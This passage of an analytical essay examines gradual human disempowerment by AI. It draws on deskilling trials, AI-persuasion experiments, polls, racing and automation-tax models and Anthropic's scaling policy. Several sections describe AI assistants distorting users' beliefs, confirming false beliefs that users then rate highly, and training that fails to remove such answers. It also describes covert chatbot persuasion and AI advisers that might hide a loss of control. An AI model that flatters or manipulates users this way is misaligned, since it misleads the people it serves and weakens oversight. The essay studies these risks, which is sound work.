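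### Rising prosperity

Economic growth can hide a loss of bargaining power, as in Duvenaud's account. Suppose an economy triples in size over ten years, while the share of income that people earn by working falls from 60 percent to 30 percent. If total income was 100 at the start, workers' earnings rise from 60 to 90, a gain of 50 percent, but a general strike would now threaten a much smaller share of the economy.

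These figures are made up, and the mechanism has obvious weaknesses. It works only on people who share in the growth, and a driver who loses his job to software will notice even if national income is rising. Governments also publish labour's share of income, so an economist could quickly spot the change in this example. Prosperity mainly takes away people's motive to look for the change or treat it as urgent.

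### Indicators that look good

The crime figures in Clarke's CompStat example misled people because police careers depended on them. An indicator can also mislead people without any tampering if its baseline has changed too.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, their four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. The system was then on some days and off others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

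| Period | AI | Patients | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

The main finding is that detection in unaided examinations fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The last row also matters, because a manager who compared days with and without AI in early 2022 would have concluded that AI raised detection by about 3 points. Detection was lower on both kinds of day than it had been the previous autumn, though on AI days the difference could be due to chance. This is a fast version of shifting baselines, since the manager would have been comparing AI with unaided detection that had already fallen. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have overstated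 the benefits of AI for the same reason.

The doctors could hardly have noticed the change by themselves. Each did an average of about 34 unaided examinations during the three months of the second period. A doctor would have found adenomas in about 10 of those patients at the old rate and about 8 at the new rate.

However, this study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have been less careful. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are much more common in older people. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but the two groups may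 have differed in unrecorded ways. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which could mean that their earlier rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

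A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI and fell to 36.3 percent afterwards. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use.

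Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any deskilling might therefore be temporary. A society that never switches its AI off is more like the Polish centres, so it could lose skills without finding out. But the Norwegian result is some evidence that people who learned a skill before they had AI can get it back. That makes lock-in through lost skills less likely within one generation. It is not evidence about people who never learned the skill.

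### People who like what is happening to them

Losing a skill is also different from losing influence. Someone who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why it measures something other than loss of skill. Its four authors include Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", and two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude.

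Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Suppose a developer wants to clear a local forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first against her own values, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. In each case she would lose influence over the decision, possibly without knowing it.

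Sharma and colleagues used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They usually couldn't see what happened to people afterwards, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Of the three types they measured, the most common at the severe level was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example would be an assistant confirming a user's belief that the government was secretly watching him. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily.

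The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where people's values matter most. About 8 percent of these conversations had moderate or severe potential for some type of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

Sharma and colleagues also classified a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't explain the whole increase. A change in who gave ratings might explain it. For example, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people would have had reason to complain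 about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

**Users rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more positively than average, across all three types.** They also gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had clearly adopted a false belief. Most users who acted on such beliefs kept believing them. Ratings were much lower when users had made judgments or taken actions that went against their values, such as sending an ex-partner a message Claude had written and immediately regretting it. This difference is partly due to the classifier, which looked for signs of regret.

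A company that judges its assistant by user ratings could see those ratings improve while more people come to believe false things. This is a real case of the proxy problem in Part I of Christiano's story.

The study is weaker evidence about changing preferences. In the December sample, Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had clearly been distorted. But their method could detect this only if the user said so in the same conversation, so it would miss people whose values had changed without their knowing it. The classifiers also make mistakes, which matters a lot when the severe cases are this rare. Finally, the study concerns individuals, and a chatbot can mislead a man about his girlfriend without the electorate losing any power over the government.

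### Dependence on AI for information

If people learned about the world mainly from AI systems, those systems could keep them from finding out that they were losing influence. Someone might design the systems to do this, or the systems might learn to give reassuring answers because users like hearing them.

AI is persuasive in open conversation. In four experiments with 18,978 conversations, AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). The advantage seemed to come from how much information the systems could supply in a short time. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and human-length messages, experts who had practised against it could be just as persuasive.

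People may also resist a machine less than they would a person. In experiments that Geoff Tomaino describes in *From People to Prompts* (2026), participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to another person and others to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino found that people saw little point in arguing with something whose opinion they couldn't change.

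Persuading someone who knows there is an argument going on is different from quietly shaping what she believes over months. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
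- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

This counts against a scenario in which a slanted assistant quickly and quietly talks the public out of its worries. It also fits Tadepalli's (2026) argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies haven't shown up outside them. Velez and colleagues reason that a chatbot can't force people into the open kind of conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy.

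But a small effect after eight weeks doesn't rule out a large one after ten years. If the effect grew by 1 point every eight weeks, it would reach 6.5 points after a year, although the experiment gives no reason to expect this. The effect may also be small because participants heard few of the arguments. The chatbot had to wait for them to mention the policy, and many people probably don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. An assistant that chose someone's news every morning would have far more opportunities to influence them. The participants could also still get information elsewhere, which people in the scenarios increasingly can't.

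The experiment also tested arguments, but unnoticed drift could depend more on what people never hear. For example, an assistant could summarise a 300-page budget without arguing for anything and leave out the page on automated benefit decisions.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs. Participants whose AI had argued for the conspiracy found it more informative and trusted AI more afterwards than the others did, much as Claude's users liked conversations that might mislead them. However, a later correction reversed the effect, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. So dependence on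 AI for information is most dangerous if all the available systems mislead people in the same way, because then nobody corrects them.

### What people already notice

Opinion polls are the best evidence against unnoticed drift, at least in the United States. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording affects the share of negative answers, but that negative answers outnumbered positive ones in every survey. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an Associated Press-NORC poll from that autumn. The Quinnipiac University Poll published another, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in September.

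| Poll | What people gave their view on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, in Roser | Whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI | 52% "more concerned than excited", 9% "more excited than concerned", 37% in between |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | How important it is for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
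| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% support |

These majorities are large and cross party lines. Worried people can also learn from published polls that most others are worried too, which helps create common knowledge. Given these numbers, Jedlička's complaint that the scenarios leave out people's ability to reflect on what is happening looks fair.

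The answers are less informative about what people would give up. In the AP-NORC poll, people rated each goal separately, so they could call all of them important. About as many wanted the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, and most also rated economic growth highly, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. The pollster's summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), says eight in ten want the government to "prioritize" human control, but someone who rates five goals as very important hasn't put any of them first. A September 2026 poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs.

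A person can be very worried about AI without recognising gradual disempowerment. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a malicious user nor a hostile machine. Someone who wants AI to stay under human control may be thinking of a robot that refuses to switch off, and may not object to an AI system that decides who gets a mortgage.

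Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture a line of self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. He saw a specific loss, but it was of his job rather than of human influence. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah whom they also interviewed, complained that the president was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. She came closer to describing a loss of influence, though she blamed a politician whom voters can replace.

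To find out whether people recognise the loss of human influence, a pollster would have to ask about it specifically. For example, she could ask whether people like the respondent have more or less say in government decisions than five years ago, whether AI has anything to do with that, and whether the country could take back control of those decisions if it wanted to. A large majority could be worried about AI and still be confident that the country could take back control.

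The polls therefore make it very unlikely that the public will stay content until the end as it loses influence. The drift could still go unnoticed if people worry about AI in general but misjudge what they are losing and how permanent the loss is. That is close to the public's vague unease in Part I of Christiano's story.

### Couldn't people just ask their AI?

If people have honest AI advisers that are better analysts than any human, a legislator could ask hers whether voters are losing influence, what is causing it and how long the country has to reverse it. This objection is especially hard for Kulveit and colleagues to answer. They try to make their case without assuming that AI systems seek power, so they can't easily say that the advisers would lie to protect themselves.

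Shulman raised a similar objection to the Production Web, and some people Kulveit talked to about "Gradual Disempowerment" raised a looser version.

The persuasion experiments strengthen the objection. If open argument moves opinion much more than covert argument, an adviser that openly explained the danger might easily outweigh one that quietly played it down. The corrections in the conspiracy experiment also worked.

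One reply is that the advisers may have the same blind spots as the indicators. An adviser that relied on the Polish centres' figures for early 2022 would report that AI was helping doctors find more adenomas. It might also have learned to give answers that people like. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores possible answers during training, on 360 artificial conversations designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering the user. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So training of this kind wouldn't reliably remove the problem.

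This reply rejects the objection's premise, because an adviser that repeats a misleading statistic is less capable than the objection assumes. But people would need the warning early, and early advisers are the most likely to have these faults. Even an excellent adviser might be unable to say when the loss would become permanent. An honest estimate of "somewhere between three and thirty years" would barely help the legislator.

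People may also not ask. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged for distorting reality, users often asked Claude to confirm what they already believed and rarely tested it. These were problem cases, so they don't show how most people behave. But not everyone has to ask, because one newspaper could put the question to ten systems and print the answers. With so many people already worried, it is hard to believe that nobody would.

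Getting people to believe the right answer would be harder. People who got warnings of a permanent loss from some AI systems and reassurance from others would have to decide which to trust, and participants in the conspiracy experiment trusted AI more after it had misled them. Weaker AI may also have already changed what institutions want, as Kulveit argues. Ministry officials who had come to see public consultation as a waste of time might not ask their adviser how to preserve it.

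Even with perfect advisers, people might know about a problem and still not agree to stop it. For example, every shipping company might have an honest adviser who explains that automation is slowly taking decisions away from people, that the company's owners will probably regret it, and that its main rival will automate next month whatever the company does. If the owners then ask what to do, the honest advice may be to automate first.

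## Could a loss of influence that everyone sees still continue?

A shipping company that automates because its rival is about to may be acting sensibly, provided waiting would hurt it as much as its owners think. Two published models give the conditions under which well-informed rivals would go ahead even though they all end up worse off. Real companies and voters behave less neatly than these models describe.

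### A race in which everyone knows the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

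A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is the team's "enmity" toward its rivals. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ also matters, because when it is small, the teams are close together and cutting corners can easily change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. Suppose that *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero at full safety.

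Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, *e* is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win with a level just under 0.2. It would do so, because it values losing at zero and prefers a nearly 20 percent chance of success. To stay ahead, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the second team could catch up only by cutting its own to zero. The leader wins, with a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

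In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability, and the weakest teams take the largest risks. The table applies the paper's formulas to four examples.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
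| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when the teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. In the first row, a race with no risk becomes very dangerous once the teams can compare themselves. But in the third row, where the teams are less hostile, making all the information public is safer than letting each team know only its own strength.

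All the teams in the model know exactly how dangerous it is to cut corners, and they do it anyway, so the model is a clear example of competition that people notice but cannot stop. The information the teams have about each other concerns who is ahead. The model therefore suggests some caution about publishing rankings of countries by how much they have automated, but it gives no reason to hide figures on how much influence people have lost.

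The race also has a finish line, which gradual disempowerment lacks. The model is therefore closer to a single round of the prisoner's dilemma than to a repeated game, where restraint has more chance to develop.

### Firms that automate away their customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) studied a slower process in *The AI Layoff Trap*. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff with AI reduces spending on its own products and those of its rivals. The paper assumes that every firm can see this coming, and examines whether foresight is enough to prevent it.

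One of their numerical examples has seven identical firms. A worker costs 1 and an AI system that does the same task costs 0.30, so a firm that replaces a worker saves 0.70. The laid-off worker recovers 30 percent of his income from a new job or benefits and loses the other 0.70. He would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses 0.35 in sales. The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that laid him off bears only 0.05.

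Each further task is harder to automate, so firms don't automate everything at once. In the example, a firm that has automated a fraction α of its tasks pays an extra α to automate the next one, so it continues until α reaches 0.70 − 0.05, or 65 percent. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at 0.70 − 0.35, or 35 percent.

In general, let *g* be the saving per task, ℓ the industry's lost sales, *N* the number of firms, and *k* how quickly the difficulty rises. As long as both results lie between 0 and 1:

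- Competing firms automate a share (*g* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of their tasks.
- Firms that decided together would automate (*g* − ℓ)/*k*.
- The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist.

Both owners and workers lose from the excess. With these numbers, automating 35 percent of tasks would raise each firm's profit by about 0.061 per task. At 65 percent, the gain is about 0.016, so competition eliminates almost three quarters of the potential gain. Workers' total income falls by 46 percent, but joint restraint would have limited the fall to about 25 percent.

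No firm can improve matters by holding back. The best choice for each is 65 percent whatever the others do, because a firm that holds back still loses customers when its rivals lay them off. Talking doesn't help either, since the firms already agree about what is happening.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies. This table applies their formulas to the same seven firms.

| Policy | Share of tasks that firms automate | Share that would maximise joint profit |
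|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Retraining doubles the income that laid-off workers recover, to 60% | 67% | 50% |
| Six of the seven firms agree to act together | 40% for members, 65% for the other firm | 35% |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income makes people better off, but it gives a firm the same extra business whether or not the firm automates another task. A tax on profits takes the same share of any profit, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Retraining helps more, because workers who find good jobs keep spending, and it would remove the excess automation entirely if they recovered all their income. The agreement among six firms looks promising in the table, but each member would gain by breaking it, and rivals can't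 easily check how much work a firm has automated.

Only the automation tax fully corrects the problem. It charges each firm for the 0.30 in sales that the firm costs the others, and the government could spend the revenue on retraining.

In the model, the excess is larger when AI produces more than the worker it replaces, because each firm hopes to take customers from its rivals, and the gains cancel out when they all try. Falling wages reduce the excess but don't eliminate it.

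The model is simple, with one industry, one period and identical firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the effect may be too small to detect if laid-off workers find new jobs quickly enough. They present it as a vulnerability and don't claim that it has already caused a crisis. They cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and whose chief executive, Jack Dorsey, expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Dorsey evidently foresaw that others would automate, but it isn't clear from this whether he also expected Block to lose customers as a result.

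There is a bigger difficulty in applying the model to gradual disempowerment. These firms regret automating because they need human customers. In Critch's Production Web, automated companies sell mostly to one another. If workers' spending no longer mattered to the industry, ℓ would be zero, and the seven firms would automate 70 percent of their tasks without regretting it. The excess would disappear, along with the firms' reason to support a tax, while people lost influence faster. **Owners have a selfish reason to want restraint only while they still depend on the people they are replacing.**

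### Anthropic drops a promise to pause

Some AI companies describe being in this kind of trap. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that set safety requirements for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It dropped this unconditional commitment in February 2026.

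Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

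Some conditional commitments remain. Anthropic says that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Both commitments apply only when waiting is unlikely to put Anthropic behind a competitor with weak safety measures.

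In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, such as protecting its models from theft by the most capable governments. And the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that the risk was high. This uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act.

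The last of these reasons is a failure to notice, and it affected a company with full access to its own models. Better evidence might have made coordination easier, even in what looks like a clear case of competition.

The post also contains evidence against the idea that competition always prevents companies from showing restraint. Anthropic had already introduced one set of stricter safeguards on its own, at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's original one within months of its release.

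Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Its signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, whom Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, identifies with a movement for faster technological development. The signatories therefore probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

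The statement also accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic announced and explained the February change in public, so "quietly" is a poor description. But the change did weaken the pledge, and Anthropic made it before experiencing the problem it gave as the reason.

Less than two weeks after the statement, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down alone after all. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called this very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic's shares rose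 on the news.

The share price rose, so investors did not penalize the restraint, though they may have expected a short delay to cost little. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap in the training cycle. Even if the pause was real, it lasted only six weeks, which is far short of stopping.

All this is weak evidence about how a society would behave. Anthropic chose to enter the race, and it needs investors who expect it to do well. People who thought nobody should race would mostly have started a different organisation or none. Its policy also covers catastrophes such as biological attacks, whereas gradual disempowerment could come from thousands of ordinary uses that the policy would allow. Most importantly, a company cannot make its rivals follow the same rule, while a legislature can.

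### Is competition an excuse?

A company that wants to continue has a reason to say that it can't stop. The political scientist Dave Karpf was sceptical of Amodei's appeals for the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

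Competition could be both a real constraint and an excuse. A company that is truly trapped by competition should welcome a rule that binds its rivals equally, so finding fault with every version of such a rule would suggest that it is making excuses. Anthropic does well on this test in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Karpf reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to his plan for regulation. But it is easy to support a rule before anyone has written it, and *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests.

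People may also believe their own excuse for continuing. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defended Anthropic's position with a calculation. Suppose a company thinks that AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if the company leads, and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. It would then expect stopping alone to make the outcome worse. But every company can reason this way. If three rivals each believe that they are the safest, at least two of them are wrong, and all three will continue, even if waiting would not reduce their profits.

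If companies are mainly using competition as an excuse, the loss of human influence is easier to stop than they suggest, because a government could impose a rule without ruining any of them. The rule would also meet more resistance, since the companies would fight it despite having claimed to want it.

### Voters who turned data centres away

On 3 November 2026, ordinary voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, proposing various restrictions on construction. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

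These votes are better evidence than an opinion poll because they had consequences. A town that turns away a data centre usually gives up construction work and tax revenue, and it can expect a neighbouring town to take them. If competition always prevented restraint, voters would have accepted the projects for fear of losing them to the next town. The voters also decided quickly, without waiting for a national policy.

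However, the opponents mainly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which are local harms that are easy to see. Many voters may have thought that their town would be better off without the project, in which case they weren't making a sacrifice. Residents and employers can also go on using AI that runs elsewhere after their town refuses a building. The same voters might be much less willing to ban AI from the local hospital if that meant longer waits.

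The ballots suggest that people won't accept just anything that brings in money, but they don't show that people would pay to keep their influence over decisions, which is less visible than a water bill.

### What a state can do about its own firms

A government can restrain competition between companies in one country by setting the same rule for all of them, so that none is at a disadvantage for obeying it. In the automation model, a tax of 0.30 per task brings all seven firms down to 35 percent, and their owners end up richer if the government returns the revenue to them. A tax authority can also demand payroll and purchasing records that a firm would never show its rivals.

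Companies that sell AI, which the model leaves out, would still oppose the tax because they would lose business even if their customers gained. But this is an ordinary political fight, and governments sometimes win those, as Ngo and Shulman pointed out in their replies to Christiano and Critch.

Foreign competition is harder to address. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push automation offshore, and suggest coordination between countries or a border charge like those in carbon policy. Their result for partial agreements shows how much restraint weakens when it covers only some firms. Suppose four of the seven firms are in one country, whose government cares only about their profits. It would count four sevenths of the lost sales and hold its firms to 50 percent, because foreign firms would get much of the benefit of a lower figure. The three firms abroad would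 stay at 65 percent. A government that also cared about its workers' incomes would choose a lower figure for its own firms, but it couldn't lower the figure abroad.

There are far fewer powerful states than companies, which should lower the risk of disaster, but states may also be more hostile to one another. In the racing model with μ at 2 and all capabilities public, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45 percent risk of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 1 face a 42 percent risk. Replacing several mildly hostile companies with two bitterly hostile governments would therefore reduce the risk very little.

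People who want AI development to slow down also disagree about foreign rivals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei, whom he quotes, considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first.

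Both are writing about the most advanced AI models, where falling behind could affect national power. Much of the delegation in gradual disempowerment matters less to national power. A country that kept human judges, teachers and benefits officers would pay more for those services but wouldn't lose a war as a result, whereas it might if it kept human officers in charge of every drone. Competition between states is therefore a good explanation for losing human control of armies and major industries, but a weaker one for courts and schools. The extra costs could still add up, especially for a country whose economy was already growing more slowly than its rivals'.

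### Seen, stoppable and mishandled

People could also understand the decline, have the power to stop it, and still handle it badly. In Diamond's scheme, this is a failure at the last stage, where a society tries to solve a problem but doesn't succeed. Neither better information about the trend nor an agreement with rivals would be enough to prevent this failure.

A government could easily make this mistake in the automation model. Suppose it has no foreign rivals and sees that firms are automating too much. Its voters are angry at the owners, so it introduces a large tax on profits and spends the money on a basic income. Both policies are popular and may do some good, but the firms continue to automate 65 percent of their tasks. After ten years, the government concludes that nobody can slow automation, even though a different tax could have done so.

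Officials can also choose the right policy and carry it out too slowly. Anthropic describes a version of this problem in its research on biological risks. It supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A ministry that commissioned a two-year review of AI in its benefits system might likewise find that the system had been replaced before the review was finished.

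From the outside, mismanagement looks a lot like unstoppable competition, because in both cases people see the problem, try to fix it and fail. Comparing countries may help to tell them apart. If another country under similar pressure tries a different policy and succeeds, the first country failed because it chose the wrong policy, and competition did not make that failure unavoidable.

Incompetence alone is probably a poor explanation for a permanent loss of influence. Governments often correct their mistakes when they have time, and a gradual decline gives them more time than a sudden takeover would. Failed attempts become more dangerous if each one takes years in which people lose the skills and bargaining power they would need for the next.

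## When does monitoring help, and when is binding coordination needed?

A government needs two kinds of monitoring to find out that a policy isn't working while it still has time to try another. Condition monitoring measures whether human influence is falling, and compliance monitoring checks whether the parties to a rule or agreement are keeping it. If a law requires a human judge in every trial, an inspector who visits courts to check that judges are present is monitoring compliance. A researcher who studies whether the judges ever depart from the verdicts an AI system drafts for them is monitoring conditions.

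Monitoring conditions is the obvious remedy when people don't notice the drift. When they see the decline but can't stop it because of competition, they need binding coordination, an agreement or law under which someone monitors compliance and penalises breaches, so that restraint is worthwhile for each actor.

### Matching remedies to assumptions

Nobody can be sure in advance whether people will fail to notice gradual disempowerment or will notice it and be unable to stop it. It therefore matters what monitoring would do if people could not act on what they noticed, and what binding coordination would do if they did not notice the problem.

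| Remedy | If people miss the decline | If people see it but competition traps them |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of human influence | Voters and ministers can act in time | Everyone has better figures and keeps delegating |
| Disclosure of which decisions AI makes | Customers, staff and investors can object | Rivals may copy the leader, but inspectors gain useful records |
| Forecasts | People learn roughly how long they have | Companies know more exactly what they will regret |
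| Tax on automation | Restrains even firms that don't understand the harm, but the government probably sets it too low | Slows automation at home, while firms abroad continue |
| Human decisions required by law | Staff may approve whatever AI suggests | Careful companies no longer lose business to careless domestic rivals |
| Enforceable treaty | States don't sign, or they limit only the obvious dangers | States can hold back without falling behind |

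A tax depends less than the other remedies on what companies believe. In the seven-firm example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, managers who didn't realise that layoffs lose them customers would automate 70 percent of tasks without a tax. A tax of 0.30 per task would stop them at 40 percent, even if they thought it was pointless. But the government has to know how large the damage is to set the right rate. If it believed the damage was half its actual size, it would charge 0.15, and the same managers would automate 55 percent.

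Laws that require human decisions are easier to evade. A bank could comply by having one loan officer approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. If she and her managers believe that the AI is nearly always right, they will see little wrong with this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value is lost to a limit, the more reason companies have to get around it.

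Kulveit and colleagues suggest conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a government adopts a certain policy. For example, traders could bet on how often courts will overrule AI decisions in 2035, with one market that applies if parliament passes a law on human oversight and another that applies if it doesn't. The organisers would refund the bets in the market that didn't apply. The difference between the two prices would give a rough estimate of the law's effect, although it could be skewed because parliament might be more likely to pass the law if things were already going badly. The outcome also has to be measurable, and a poor metric would limit how good the forecast could be.

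### Three ways to measure human influence

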